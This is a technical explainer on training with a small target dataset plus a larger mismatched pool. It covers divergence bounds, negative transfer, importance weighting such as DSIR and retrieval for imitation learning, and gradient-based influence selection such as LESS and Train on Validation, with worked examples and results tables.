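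A simpler version of the divergence, based on single classifiers, is easy to estimate. One trains a classifier to tell the two sources apart, adds its error rates on each, subtracts the sum from 1 and doubles the result. Liu and colleagues used a classifier to tell web images from their tasks' own images, and it was right 90.2 per cent of the time. That gives a divergence of about 1.6, half of which is 0.8. Even if the model made no errors on the pool and λ were zero, the bound would allow 80 per cent errors on the target, which is worse than guessing at random between two classes. Yet the web images raised Liu and colleagues' accuracy on aircraft by about 20 points. The bound is only an upper limit on the target error, and when it is this loose it doesn't show whether a pool will help.

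Ben-David and colleagues also analyse a weighted mixture, but their weight is on the target, so it equals 1 − a here. The weighted error differs from the target error by at most a·(½·divergence + λ), which corresponds to the bias. The sampling error grows with the square root of a²/m + (1 − a)²/n, the same expression as in the problem of the averages.

The bias enters this bound without being squared, so the result differs from Stein's. The weight on the pool that minimises the bound is above zero only while n is below C/(½·divergence + λ)², where C measures the complexity of the class of classifiers. Beyond that point, the best weight is zero. The threshold has the same form as the cap of d/gap², so in both calculations a pool matters most while n is small compared with the complexity of the problem divided by the squared gap. On real sentiment data, intermediate weights did better than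 using either source alone or weighting all examples equally.

Reeve, Cannings and Samworth (2021) point out in *Adaptive transfer learning* that bounds of this type also do not guarantee that the error approaches its minimum as the data grow, unless the divergence is zero. Such a guarantee needs an assumption about how the two data sources are related, and the paper gives an example of a helpful relation. Medical records count people as at risk of a disease only if they tested positive, while a small random sample tests everybody. If a quarter of the people at risk get tested, regardless of their other characteristics, someone with a true risk of 50 per cent has a 12.5 per cent chance of a positive record. The records still rank people correctly, so only the threshold is wrong, and a few target examples can correct it even though they are too few to teach the ranking.

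### Source-dominated and target-dominated regimes

In the problem of the averages, mixing the sources can at most halve the error of the better single source, so it does not make the error shrink faster as data accumulate. Researchers use minimax theory to study when a faster rate is possible. They analyze the best method's error on the hardest problem in a given class, so their conclusions hold for every method but can be pessimistic about an ordinary problem.

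Xiang, Zhou and Yang (2026), in *Synergistic Learning in Domain Adaptation with a Known Link*, a paper from October 2026, divide the error of the better single source by the error of the combination. They speak of synergy when this ratio grows without limit as the data grow. For a pool (their "source") of a given size, increasing the number of target examples can lead through four regimes:

| Regime | Better source on its own | Does adding the other give a faster rate? |
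|---|---|---|
| Source dominating | Pool | No |
| Source leading | Pool | Yes |
| Target leading | Target examples | Yes |
| Target dominating | Target examples | No |

The two middle regimes do not always exist. If the correct output depends on the input in the same way in both sources, and no kind of input is vastly more common in the target than in the pool, combining them only matches the faster of the two individual rates. Synergy requires each dataset to provide something the other lacks. In one of their settings, the pool contains noisy measurements of a quantity and the target task is to estimate its running total, like combining speed readings with position readings. By their rates, a pool of 10,000 readings with ordinary smoothness would give synergy between roughly 10,000 and 4.6 million target readings (ignoring constants), far more than the few examples considered here.

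Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, finds a range of target sample sizes, including small ones, where combining the pool with the target data beats using either alone. In this setting, only the distribution of inputs differs between the two sources, and the pool has little data in regions where the target has a good deal. In an illustrative case with one input variable and a pool of 13,500 examples, the range starts at about 24 target examples, so it would include the hospital's 40. The gain is modest. With all constants set to one, the combined error is about 0.043, against 0.058 for the pool alone and 0.085 for the target examples alone.

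A pool example can be worth much less than a target example even when the pool and target agree on the correct outputs. Wang, Deb and Mukherjee (2025), in *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds*, study target inputs that vary in only d of the D dimensions in which the pool varies. In the simplest case, m pool examples count as m^((2β+d)/(2β+D)) target examples, where β now measures the smoothness of the function to learn. With β = 2, d = 2 and D = 20, a pool of 270,000 counts as about 23 target examples, because most of the pool lies too far from the target inputs to be informative about them.

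### Negative transfer

Negative transfer occurs when adding training data from another source makes a model do worse on the target. In the table of averages, unweighted pooling starts to cause it somewhere between 10 and 40 target examples.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, measured the effect of adding general data in language models with eight billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 examples of a specialised task, either alone or mixed with 9,000 random examples from a general collection of questions with worked answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

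| Model and task | Before fine-tuning | 1,000 target examples | With 9,000 random pool examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, average of 8 tasks | 67.9 | 68.7 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3, average of 8 tasks | 73.5 | 74.4 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3, financial sentiment | 80.1 | 72.2 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3, questions on privacy policies | 52.3 | 66.5 | 53.9 |

On the privacy questions, the random data removed nearly all of the improvement from training on the target examples. The same data helped Llama on all eight tasks, but more than half of its average gain came from one contract task. On that task, training on the target examples alone had cut accuracy from 59.9 to 41.1 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the random data harm Qwen more because its initial performance is higher and poor data can more easily reduce it.

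They also varied the number of target examples on one financial task with Llama, this time choosing the pool examples instead of drawing them at random. The pool added 14.0 points with 100 target examples and 3.7 with 2,000. The variance account predicts this decline.

Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, looked for the cause of the harm. They generated eight kinds of question from 110 neuroscience papers and fine-tuned models on many mixtures of them. Each mixture had 6,000 examples and excluded the kind used for testing. On questions that require combining several facts, Qwen3-32B scored 20 per cent before fine-tuning and 22 per cent after training on the other seven kinds equally. Leaving out three of those kinds raised the score to 34 per cent. Most of the difference came from critiques of research methods. Replacing an average kind with these critiques lowered accuracy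 by 9.7 points.

The effects also depended on direction. Training on definitions raised accuracy on questions that combine facts by 5.3 points compared with training on an average kind of data, but adding those questions to a mixture lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points. A single distance between two kinds of data can't represent this, because a distance is the same in both directions. The size of the effects is less certain, because an automatic rule scored the models' answers against references written by another model. When Siboni and Rostami counted only one-sentence answers, the two largest effects remained and two others disappeared or reversed.

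Siboni and Rostami's estimates for two model families agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.88. This is compatible with the difference Wang and colleagues found between Llama and Qwen, because Siboni and Rostami compared kinds of data with one another. Two models can rank kinds of data similarly even if an average sample helps only one of them.

Other studies suggest that severe harm usually does not occur but is hard to predict. *Donors and Recipients* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a task in one language improved results on the same task in other languages on average, though 7.1 per cent of cases lost at least one point. *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025) tested a model with three billion weights and found that neither the quality of the training data nor their similarity to the target reliably explained which data helped.

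One likely mechanism is that the model shifts where it draws the line between two answers. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on translated examples for a Hebrew task: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On other Hebrew tests, three strong models then labelled 59 to 75 per cent of the "neither" pairs as contradictions. A similar shift could lead the hospital's model to label uncertain findings as definite.

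### Where large pretrained models depart from the theory

The formulas assume that the model learns only from the two datasets, but a pretrained model has already learned a great deal. If pretraining counted as a third, independent estimate, its reciprocal error would be added to the sum. Suppose that pretraining is worth 100 target examples, the pool is worth 25, and the hospital has ten of its own. The pool then lowers the error by 19 per cent, whereas without pretraining it would have lowered it by 71 per cent. Its real contribution is probably smaller, because a general pool overlaps with the pretraining data. Weighting the pool heavily is still risky, because it pulls a good model towards a worse one. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* also found that stronger models gained less.

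The theory is also too pessimistic because it fits a single average to both sources, so any difference between them causes bias. A large model can recognise a radiology report and treat it differently from an arithmetic problem, so λ may be close to zero even when the two look very different. Conflict is more likely when the inputs look alike but the conventions differ, for example if the pool contained another hospital's reports.

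The weight a may not work as intended either. A model with enough capacity can fit every training example almost perfectly, which brings the loss close to zero whatever the value of a, so a mainly affects the path that training takes and where it stops. Giving the hospital's 40 reports half the weight in the objective would also count each one as much as 338 pool examples, which makes the model more likely to memorise the reports. The theory also leaves out the order of the training examples, but Siboni and Rostami found that reordering the same examples changed the results when harmful data were among them.

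Choosing the weight a is harder with few labels, because ten held-back reports are too few to tell a good weight from a mediocre one. A low weight is the safer guess, since in the averages problem any weight below 2a* helps, but one far above it can do a lot of harm.

Finally, using one weight for the whole pool means treating trivia, letters and summaries as equally distant from a radiology report. Suppose that, in the example with one average, 500 pool examples had a squared gap of 0.01 and all the others had 0.04. Those 500 would be worth 83 target examples, and the rest would be worth at most 25, however many there were.

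## Importance weights

To favour the few pool examples that resemble the target, a practitioner can give each example its own weight. The classical choice is the importance weight, which for an input x is

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

where p(x) is the probability of x under the target distribution and q(x) is its probability under the pool's distribution. An input that is four times as common in the target as in the pool has a weight of 4.

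These weights turn an average over the pool into an average over the target. Let f(x) be any quantity that depends on the input, such as the model's loss on it. Summed over all possible inputs, the pool average of w(x)·f(x) is

Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · f(x) = Σ p(x) · f(x)

because q(x) cancels, and the right-hand side is the target average of f. Someone who knew the weights could therefore train on the pool alone, multiply each example's loss by its weight, and on average be minimising the target loss.

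This works only if the pool covers the target, meaning q(x) is above zero for every input the target can contain. The hospital's pool has no radiology reports, so no weighting of whole inputs can make it represent them.

The loss depends on the output y as well as the input x, so the full weight is p(x, y)/q(x, y). This reduces to p(x)/q(x) only if a given input has the same correct output in both sources. When the sources differ only in their distribution of inputs, statisticians call this covariate shift. If another hospital labelled its reports under different rules, a model could learn the wrong labels from them even with exactly the right p(x)/q(x) weights.

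Under target shift, also called label shift, the proportions of the outputs change, but the distribution of inputs for each output stays the same. The weight then depends only on the output (*Learning under Target Shift*, 2026). If collapsed lungs were ten times as common at the target clinic as at the source clinic, but doctors at both described them in the same words, every source report of a collapsed lung would get a weight of 10.

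### Effective sample size

Unequal weights make an average noisier, because a few heavy examples dominate it. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision:

(Σw)² / Σw²

Suppose that a pool of 10,000 examples contains 200 of a type that makes up 80 per cent of the target. This type is 2 per cent of the pool, so each of the 200 has a weight of 0.80/0.02 = 40. Each of the other 9,800 has a weight of 0.20/0.98, or about 0.2. The weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to about 320,400, so the effective sample size is 10,000²/320,400, or about 312. This is more than 200 because the other 9,800 examples represent the remaining fifth of the target with almost no noise.

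For a large pool, the effective sample size is roughly N divided by the average squared weight, which is 32 here. Viel (2026), in *Nearest-neighbour matching on unbounded supports and covariate shift transfer*, assumes this average is finite and shows that estimators need some such condition to reach the usual convergence rates. If the average is infinite, the effective sample size as a share of the pool shrinks towards zero as the pool grows.

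The calculation assumes we know that 80 per cent of the target is of this type. With ten target examples, the estimated share has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/10), or about 13 percentage points. An error of that size in either direction moves the weight of this type only between 34 and 46, but moves the weight of everything else between 0.33 and 0.08, a factor of more than four. There is also an 11 per cent chance that all ten examples are of this type. The estimated weight of the other 9,800 pool examples would then be zero, and the model would train on nothing that resembles the remaining fifth of the target. With 40 examples, the standard error falls to 6 points and the risk of a zero weight almost disappears. A practitioner would also have to discover the types.

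### DSIR: weights from word counts

Nobody can estimate the probability of a whole document directly, since almost every document in a large collection is unique. DSIR, short for Data Selection with Importance Resampling, estimates the ratio from a crude summary of each document instead. Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, used it to choose pretraining text from the Pile, a collection of 1.6 billion passages. It has three steps:

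1. **Count.** A program lists every word and every pair of adjacent words in a document and assigns each to one of 10,000 numbered buckets. "Alice is eating" gives five entries, and in the paper's example "is" and "eating" happen to share a bucket. Counting entries over the target examples, and over a sample of the pool, gives each bucket's share in each source.
2. **Weight.** A document's weight is a product with one factor per entry: the bucket's target share divided by its pool share. If "effusion" makes up 1 per cent of target entries and 0.001 per cent of pool entries, each occurrence multiplies the weight by 1,000.
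3. **Resample.** The program draws documents at random without replacement, with chances proportional to their weights, until it has filled the budget.

DSIR's random draw keeps some variety. Selecting the 100 highest-weighted examples from the pool of 10,000 would yield only the common type, whereas DSIR would draw about 76 of the common type and 24 others. However, because DSIR draws without replacement, it is limited by how many examples of each type the pool contains. A draw of 1,000 would include all 200 of the common type and about 800 others, so a type that makes up 80 per cent of the target would make up only 20 per cent of the training set.

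Xie, Santurkar and colleagues continued pretraining RoBERTa on 25 million selected passages and then fine-tuned it on eight classification datasets. The average score was 82.2 without the extra pretraining, 82.6 with random passages, 83.5 with text that experts had chosen, and 83.8 with DSIR. Two of the eight datasets accounted for about four-fifths of DSIR's gain over random passages. Selecting passages for the wrong target lowered scores, by 6 per cent on average when they used the worst-matching of the eight datasets.

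They also tried estimating the weights with a classifier that distinguishes target text from pool text. If the classifier trains on equal numbers of each and gives an example a probability f of coming from the target, the weight is f/(1 − f), so a probability of 0.9 gives a weight of 9. This did about 0.6 points worse than counting.

In these experiments the target sample was the full set of unlabelled inputs from a dataset. A handful of examples is much harder for the method. Xia and colleagues used DSIR to choose 5 per cent of their pool for Llama-2-7B and compared it with a random 5 per cent:

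| Test | Target examples | Before fine-tuning | Random 5% | DSIR 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TydiQA | 9 | 46.4 | 52.7 | 44.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 69 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 36.8 |
| MMLU | 285 | 45.6 | 46.5 | 46.1 |

On the two tests with the fewest target examples, training on the documents DSIR selected gave worse results than no training at all. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the nearly empty table of counts. The hospital would have the same problem, because its 4,700 words yield about 9,400 entries, which would leave nearly 40 per cent of the 10,000 buckets empty even if no entry repeated. An empty bucket has a target share of zero, so a document with even one word from that bucket gets a weight of zero. Adding a small number to every count avoids the zeros, but the weights then depend heavily on the number added. Using fewer buckets fills the table but puts unrelated words in the same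 bucket.

Xia and colleagues also noticed that DSIR tends to select short texts. The product in step 2 may be the reason. On average, a pool text's words are more typical of the pool than of the target, so each additional word tends to lower the weight. Xie, Santurkar and colleagues removed passages shorter than 40 words before selecting.

### Robot retrieval and the missing denominator

In imitation learning, a robot's policy, the network that turns what the robot senses into actions, learns to copy human demonstrations. The target examples are the individual steps of a few demonstrations of one task, and the pool holds recordings of many other tasks. Several methods retrieve helpful steps from the pool by comparing embeddings. Behavior Retrieval embeds pairs of situations and actions, Flow Retrieval embeds the movement between video frames, and SAILOR embeds short sequences of actions.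 All three keep every pool step whose distance to at least one target step is below a threshold. STRAP instead matches stretches of a recording and allows for differences in speed.

Xie, Chand and colleagues (2025), in *Data Retrieval with Importance Weights for Few-Shot Imitation Learning*, show that the distance rule amounts to an importance weight with its denominator missing. Their argument uses kernel density estimation, which places a bell-shaped bump on every known point and takes the average height of the bumps at z as the density there:

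density(z) ∝ average over target points z′ of exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2h²)

The bandwidth h sets the width of the bumps. With h = 0.1, a target point at distance 1 contributes billions of times as much as a point at distance 1.2, so the nearest point determines nearly all of the density. Ranking by nearest distance is therefore the same as ranking by this density with a bandwidth close to zero. With h = 1, two points at distance 1.2 contribute more than one at distance 1, and a single stray target point has much less effect.

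This estimates p, the numerator, but the rule does not account for how common a step is in the pool. Suppose that reaching for an object and setting a pudding beside a plate are equally common in the target demonstrations, but the pool has 50 reaches for every such placement. If both steps pass the threshold, the retrieved data also have 50 reaches for every placement. Similarly, on a simulated task with a mug and a pudding, about 40 per cent of the data Behavior Retrieval selected came from the opening moments of recordings, which look alike in many tasks.

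Viel avoids the problem with a different nearest-neighbour rule. It matches each target input to a fixed number of its nearest pool inputs, and counts the matches as zero if those inputs are too far away. Within that limit, a target input gets the same number of matches however crowded its region of the pool is. The robot methods keep every pool step within their distance limit, so they find more matches in crowded regions.

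Importance Weighted Retrieval, the method of Xie, Chand and colleagues, keeps the embeddings of the earlier methods and changes the selection:

1. It estimates the density of the target steps and the density of the pool steps, both with wide bumps, in an embedding of 16 or 32 numbers.
2. It divides the first density by the second at every pool step and keeps the steps with the highest ratios.
3. It trains the policy on the target and retrieved steps, with half the objective on each.

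On LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks with five target demonstrations each, the change raised the success rate by 5.8 percentage points with Behavior Retrieval's embeddings, 4.4 with Flow Retrieval's and 5.8 with SAILOR's. On three tasks with a real robot arm, Xie, Chand and colleagues report an average gain of 30 points over Behavior Retrieval, although the gain calculated from the full successes in their results is 35. The table gives success rates in per cent, using Behavior Retrieval's embeddings. Square is a simulated task of fitting a nut onto a peg.

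| Training data | Square | LIBERO, average of 5 tasks | Real robot, full successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target demonstrations only | 1 | 47.4 | 8 of 60 |
| Behavior Retrieval | 69 | 64.2 | 13 of 60 |
| Smoothed numerator only | 61 | 69.6 | not tested |
| Importance Weighted Retrieval | 84 | 70.0 | 34 of 60 |

The third row weakens the argument about the denominator, because on LIBERO wider bumps account for 5.4 of the 5.8 points and dividing by the pool's density adds only 0.4. The denominator made a large difference on Square, but that is a single task, and half the recordings in its pool show the nut going onto the wrong peg. Nobody ran the comparison on the real robot, where the gains were largest.

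The method is also not full importance weighting, because it keeps the data with the highest ratios and never resamples. Xie, Chand and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces bias, but accept it to avoid the extra noise of random sampling. On Square, success fell from 88 per cent when they retrieved half the pool to 54 per cent when they retrieved 60 per cent, which necessarily includes some wrong-peg recordings. The method gave little or no benefit with an embedding that had not been trained to be smooth, and density estimates of this kind become unreliable when embeddings have many more dimensions.

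### Do flexible networks ignore the weights?

Like a single weight on the whole pool, weights on individual examples may have little lasting effect on a network that can fit every training example. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this by training networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After enough passes through the data, the results were indistinguishable from those without weighting.

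The shape of the log-loss explains why. Let m be an example's margin, which measures how firmly the model gives the right answer. For large m, the loss is close to e^(−m), and multiplying it by a weight w gives

w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of 40 therefore has the same effect as lowering the example's margin by 3.7. That matters when margins are around 5, but training keeps increasing them, and at 500 the effect is negligible. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves that, for a linear classifier on separable data, the boundary ends up as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class, whatever the weights. A weight of 3, for instance, is the same as three copies of an example, and copies in the same place do not move the boundary. The paper also proves related results for deep networks.

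Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that importance weights lose their effect late in training because of the loss function's exponential tail. They replace it with a tail that falls like 1/m^α, where m is the margin and α is a positive constant. Doubling every margin then divides every example's loss by the same number, so a weight of 40 has as much effect late in training as early on. On image tests, their weighted loss beat the weighted log-loss by up to 9 points. In one simplified setting, their theory leads them to recommend the cube of the usual weight.

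Ordinary fine-tuning also stops before the effect of the importance weights wears off. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, the predictions under the most extreme importance weights took over 100 passes through the data to settle, whereas three or four are typical. Penalizing large network weights also preserved some of the effect. Both are awkward ways to control the weighting, though, because its strength then depends on when training stops or how large the penalty is.

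Leaving examples out works better than weighting them. In the same experiments, removing part of one class shifted the network's predictions even after long training, and weighting the loss to compensate did not shift them back. DSIR and Importance Weighted Retrieval both choose examples instead of weighting the loss, so this objection mostly does not apply to them.

Wang and colleagues cite another, older objection. The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira showed in 2000 that unweighted training is the best choice, given enough data, if the model can represent the correct relation between inputs and outputs. Weights help when the model cannot represent that relation exactly, and otherwise they only add noise.

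### Weighting in a learned space

A general embedding model can sometimes supply the ratio without any target examples. CLIP-like models score how well an image matches a phrase, and that score approximates how much more likely the image is given the phrase than in general. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) describes the target domain in a phrase and uses the scores to weight a pool of captioned images. This assumes that a phrase can describe the target well, but a hospital's labelling conventions would be difficult to describe this way.

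*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, October 2026) proposes learning the space for the task. The method trains a network on labelled pool examples to compress each input into a few numbers that keep the information needed to predict the output. It then trains a classifier to tell compressed target inputs from compressed pool inputs, converts the classifier's scores into weights, and fits a predictor with the weighted loss.

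Weights in the compressed space vary less because each is the average of the original weights over all the pool inputs that compress to the same numbers. For example, if the 200 examples in the pool of 10,000 differ from the rest only in being typed in capital letters, and capitalisation does not affect the correct output, the network can discard it. Every example then has a weight of 1, and the effective sample size rises from 312 to 10,000. The guarantee fails if the compression also discards information that affects the correct output.

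The density ratio is also easier to estimate in fewer dimensions. In the theory of Jiao and colleagues, if the functions involved are moderately smooth, halving the bound on the error takes about 16 times as much data in two dimensions and about four million times as much in 20.

In their experiments, weighting in the learned space was the most accurate of four variants on all six datasets. On one dataset, it reached 91.1 per cent, compared with 84.8 for the same kind of compression without weights and 81.6 with weights from the original space. To reduce noise, they had to shrink the weights by raising them to a power of at most 1, whereas Wang and colleagues recommend cubing for networks that ignore weights.

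Starting from a pretrained network removed most of the method's advantage. On photographs of objects from four sources, it beat unweighted training on all four targets when both started from random weights. Pretraining raised the accuracy of both but helped unweighted training much more. The method then did worse on three of the four targets, including product photographs from Amazon, where it scored 85.9 per cent and unweighted training scored 95.8. Jiao and colleagues do not establish the cause. The pretrained features may already have suited all four sources, in which case Shimodaira's result would predict that weighting adds noise without correcting anything.

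## Influence scores

An influence score estimates how much training on one pool example would lower the loss on the target examples. Influence scores can rank examples differently from importance weights, which depend on how common an example is in each source. An arithmetic problem looks nothing like a radiology report, so its importance weight would be close to zero, but training on it might still make the model better at labelling reports.

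### The effect of one training step

Suppose the model takes one gradient step on a pool example x, so that its weights move from θ to θ′ = θ − η∇ℓ(θ, x). If the step is small, the loss on a target example z changes by roughly the change in each weight times the slope of the loss in that weight, summed over all weights:

ℓ(θ′, z) ≈ ℓ(θ, z) + ∇ℓ(θ, z) · (θ′ − θ)

Putting in the step and rearranging gives

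ℓ(θ, z) − ℓ(θ′, z) ≈ η ∇ℓ(θ, z) · ∇ℓ(θ, x)

The target loss therefore falls by about the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients. This is a first-order approximation because it treats the slopes as constant, although they change as the weights move. Je and Raffel used the same quantity to compare pairs of target examples, whereas here one example in each pair comes from the pool. The learning rate and averaging over the batch scale every candidate's score by the same factor, so neither affects the ranking. Adding up the predicted drops for each time the model trains on x estimates its effect over a whole training run.

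Suppose a model has only two weights and the gradient on the target example is (3, 1). Candidate A has the gradient (2, 0) and candidate B has (0, 7). Their dot products with the target gradient are 6 and 7, so B ranks first by dot product. With a learning rate of 0.01, a step on A lowers the target loss by about 0.06 and a step on B lowers it by about 0.07.

Cosine similarity divides each dot product by the lengths of both gradients. It is 6/(√10 × 2), or 0.95, for A and 7/(√10 × 7), or 0.32, for B, so A now ranks above B. A's gradient points in almost the same direction as the target's. B's gradient changes only the weight that matters less to the target, and B ranks first by dot product because its gradient is long.

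If the approximation were exact, B would be the better choice for a single step. The reason to normalise is that a gradient's length often reflects how short the example's answer is.

### Short answers have long gradients

The loss on an example is an average over the tokens of its answer, so its gradient is also an average. Suppose each token's gradient is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and an unrelated part of length 10 that differs for every token. For a one-token answer, the gradient's length is about √(1 + 100), or 10. For a 100-token answer, the unrelated parts largely cancel, and the length is about √(1 + 1), or 1.4. The one-token gradient is seven times as long but contains no more of the shared part. Real tokens are not independent, so this calculation only illustrates the pattern. However, Xia and colleagues did find that gradient length fell as answers grew longer in their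 data.

They then used each measure to choose 5 per cent of their pool for Llama-2-7B. The table gives the test score, followed by the selected examples' average length in tokens.

| Test | Random 5% | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 (105) | 47.3 (11) | 50.2 (15) |
| TydiQA | 52.7 (105) | 52.3 (20) | 56.2 (44) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 38.9 (105) | 37.4 (19) | 41.5 (101) |

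Selecting by dot product gave very short examples for all three tests and did worse than random selection on two of them. With cosine similarity, the length of the selected examples depended on the target. They were short for MMLU, whose answers are single letters, and about as long as the pool's average for BIG-Bench Hard, whose answers include written reasoning.

Xia and colleagues regard normalising as a practical fix. They argue that selecting individual tokens would be ideal, because only some tokens in an answer help the target, but that this takes too much computation.

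### How LESS works

LESS applies this idea in five steps:

1. It warms up the model by training it with LoRA on a random 5 per cent of the pool, four times over, and saves a copy of the weights after each pass.
2. For every pool example and each of the four saved copies, it computes a gradient for the LoRA weights and converts it into the step that the Adam optimiser would take. Adam keeps running averages of recent gradients and of their squares, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. A weight whose gradients are usually large therefore takes relatively smaller steps. The target examples keep their ordinary gradients, because they only measure the loss and do not train the model.
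3. It multiplies each list of 135 million numbers by a random matrix of +1s and −1s, which shortens the list to 8,192 numbers. Dot products between the short lists are close to those between the long ones.
4. It averages the target gradients within each subtask, such as one MMLU subject. It then computes the cosine similarity between each average and each pool example's Adam step, and adds the results over the four copies, weighted by the learning rate. An example's score is its highest total for any subtask.
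5. It selects the top 5 per cent of the pool and trains the final model on them.

Step 3 makes the method feasible because the shortened lists for the whole pool take up 17.7 gigabytes, while the full LoRA gradients would take about 290 terabytes at the same precision. The shortening adds a random error of about 1/√8,192, or 0.01, to each cosine similarity.

The hospital's task has no subtasks, so LESS would average the gradients of all 40 reports and compare every pool example with that average.

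### What LESS achieved on older models

The results below are mainly of historical interest, because Llama-2 and Mistral-7B are models from 2023. The scores are accuracies or similar measures out of 100.

| Test and model | Before fine-tuning | Random 5% | Whole pool | LESS 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama-2-7B | 45.6 | 46.5 | 51.6 | 50.2 |
| MMLU, Llama-2-13B | 55.3 | 53.4 | 54.5 | 54.0 |
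| MMLU, Mistral-7B | 62.4 | 60.0 | 60.4 | 61.8 |
| TydiQA, Llama-2-7B | 46.4 | 52.7 | 54.0 | 56.2 |
| TydiQA, Llama-2-13B | 53.1 | 53.0 | 54.3 | 54.6 |
| TydiQA, Mistral-7B | 49.6 | 56.9 | 57.7 | 60.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, Llama-2-7B | 38.3 | 38.9 | 43.2 | 41.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, Llama-2-13B | 46.2 | 47.0 | 50.8 | 50.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, Mistral-7B | 54.9 | 54.5 | 53.0 | 56.0 |

Training on the 5 per cent of the pool that LESS selected beat training on a random 5 per cent in all nine cases, by 2.5 points on average. Xia and colleagues describe the margin as 2 to 5 points, but in these cases it ranged from 0.6 to 3.7. LESS also beat training on the whole pool in five of the nine cases. On MMLU, however, the two stronger models did better with no fine-tuning than with LESS. The pool may have contained little that would help them answer exam questions, and a selection method can only choose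 from what the pool contains.

The best share of the pool to select also depends on the task. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, LESS with ten target examples scored 21.0 per cent, compared with 17.0 for a random 5 per cent of the pool and 30.5 for the whole pool. The pool included 100,000 examples with worked reasoning, so a limit of 13,500 left out most of the relevant data.

The examples LESS selects can be hard to predict from their topic or language. For a Bengali question about a passage, a word-matching method selected a Bengali fill-in-the-blank exercise and an embedding-based method selected a Bengali hate-speech task, while LESS selected an English question about a passage. The hospital's pool has no radiology reports, so its examples can only be matched by task. Xia and colleagues found no pattern in the examples with the lowest scores.

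Influence scores from one model often worked for choosing another model's training data. Data chosen with Llama-2-7B improved Mistral-7B by 0.6 to 4.8 points over random data. But when Llama-2-7B was trained on data chosen with three small models from another family, Pythia, it scored 48.7, 53.0 and 51.7 on TydiQA, compared with 52.7 for random data.

The next table shows how much each part of the method contributed, as the average over the three tests for Llama-2-7B.

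| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random 5% | 46.0 |
| No warm-up, ordinary gradients | 46.2 |
| Warm-up on 5%, one saved copy | 47.8 |
| Warm-up on 5%, four saved copies (standard LESS) | 49.3 |
| Warm-up on 25% | 49.9 |
| Warm-up on the whole pool | 50.5 |
| Warm-up on the whole pool, ordinary gradients instead of Adam steps | 49.7 |

Without the warm-up, the method was hardly better than random selection, probably because gradients change a lot at the start of fine-tuning, so those from the pretrained model are a poor guide to later steps. The Adam correction mattered less, adding 0.8 points on average but slightly lowering the TydiQA score. Warming up on the whole pool gave the best selection, but it requires training on all the data first, and a model trained on the whole pool would already score 49.6.

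### Train on Validation

The formula for the drop in loss is symmetric in the gradients of x and z, so a step on the pool example lowers the target loss by about as much as an equal step on the target example lowers the pool example's loss. In the case with two weights, a step of 0.01 on the target lowers the loss on A by about 0.06 and on B by about 0.07, matching the earlier drops in target loss from steps on A and B.

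*Train on Validation*, the October 2025 method of Jain and colleagues, uses this symmetry to avoid computing a gradient for every pool example. In the simplest version, one measures the model's loss on the whole pool, fine-tunes the model briefly on the target examples, and measures the pool losses again. The pool examples whose loss fell most are the ones to train on. The full algorithm also includes a warm-up:

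1. Set aside 4,096 random pool examples as a base set and train the model on them for one pass.
2. Make a copy of the model and train the copy for one pass on the target examples, at a tenth of the learning rate.
3. Compute the loss of both models on all the other pool examples, and score each one by the difference.
4. Discard the copy, go back to the base model, and repeat steps 1 to 3 until the base model has made four passes. Average the scores.
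5. Take half the budget from the highest-scoring examples and half at random from the base set.

Jain and colleagues compare the two models token by token and try three ways of combining the differences. If an answer has two tokens, and training on the target lowers the loss on one by 0.5 and raises it on the other by 0.4, the average improvement is 0.05, the average absolute change is 0.45, and the average that counts any worsening as zero is 0.25. The symmetry argument supports only the average improvement. The other two are heuristics for finding examples whose loss changes a lot after training on the target, in either direction or on some of their tokens.

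Short examples are a problem here too, because an average over a few tokens varies more, so their scores are more extreme. The method sorts the pool into ten groups by length and selects equally from each, instead of normalising.

The main experiment used Llama-3-8B, a pool of 36,864 instruction examples, 1,024 target examples and 10,000 test examples. The budget ranged from 1,024 to 8,192, and each result averages ten runs with fresh samples. The data came from three public collections of instructions with model-written answers. These were Slim Orca and two versions of Alpaca, one with answers by GPT-3.5 and the other with answers by GPT-4. In each of five set-ups, one collection was the target and the pool came from one or more of the three.

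*Train on Validation* reached a lower test loss than random selection in these set-ups, sometimes by as much as doubling the budget would have achieved. It also beat LESS in four of the five. LESS did slightly better when Slim Orca was the target and the pool held only the two Alpaca collections. As in the hospital's case, that pool contained nothing from the target distribution. The same was true of the set-up with Alpaca GPT-4 as the target, where *Train on Validation* beat LESS.

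The comparison was slightly uneven. Jain and colleagues gave LESS only its top-scoring examples, as its designers intended, but mixed random examples into their own method's selection. When they tried both policies with their own scores, mixing helped in three set-ups and hurt in two, including the one that LESS won. However, they tuned the learning rate for random selection, which put their method at a disadvantage.

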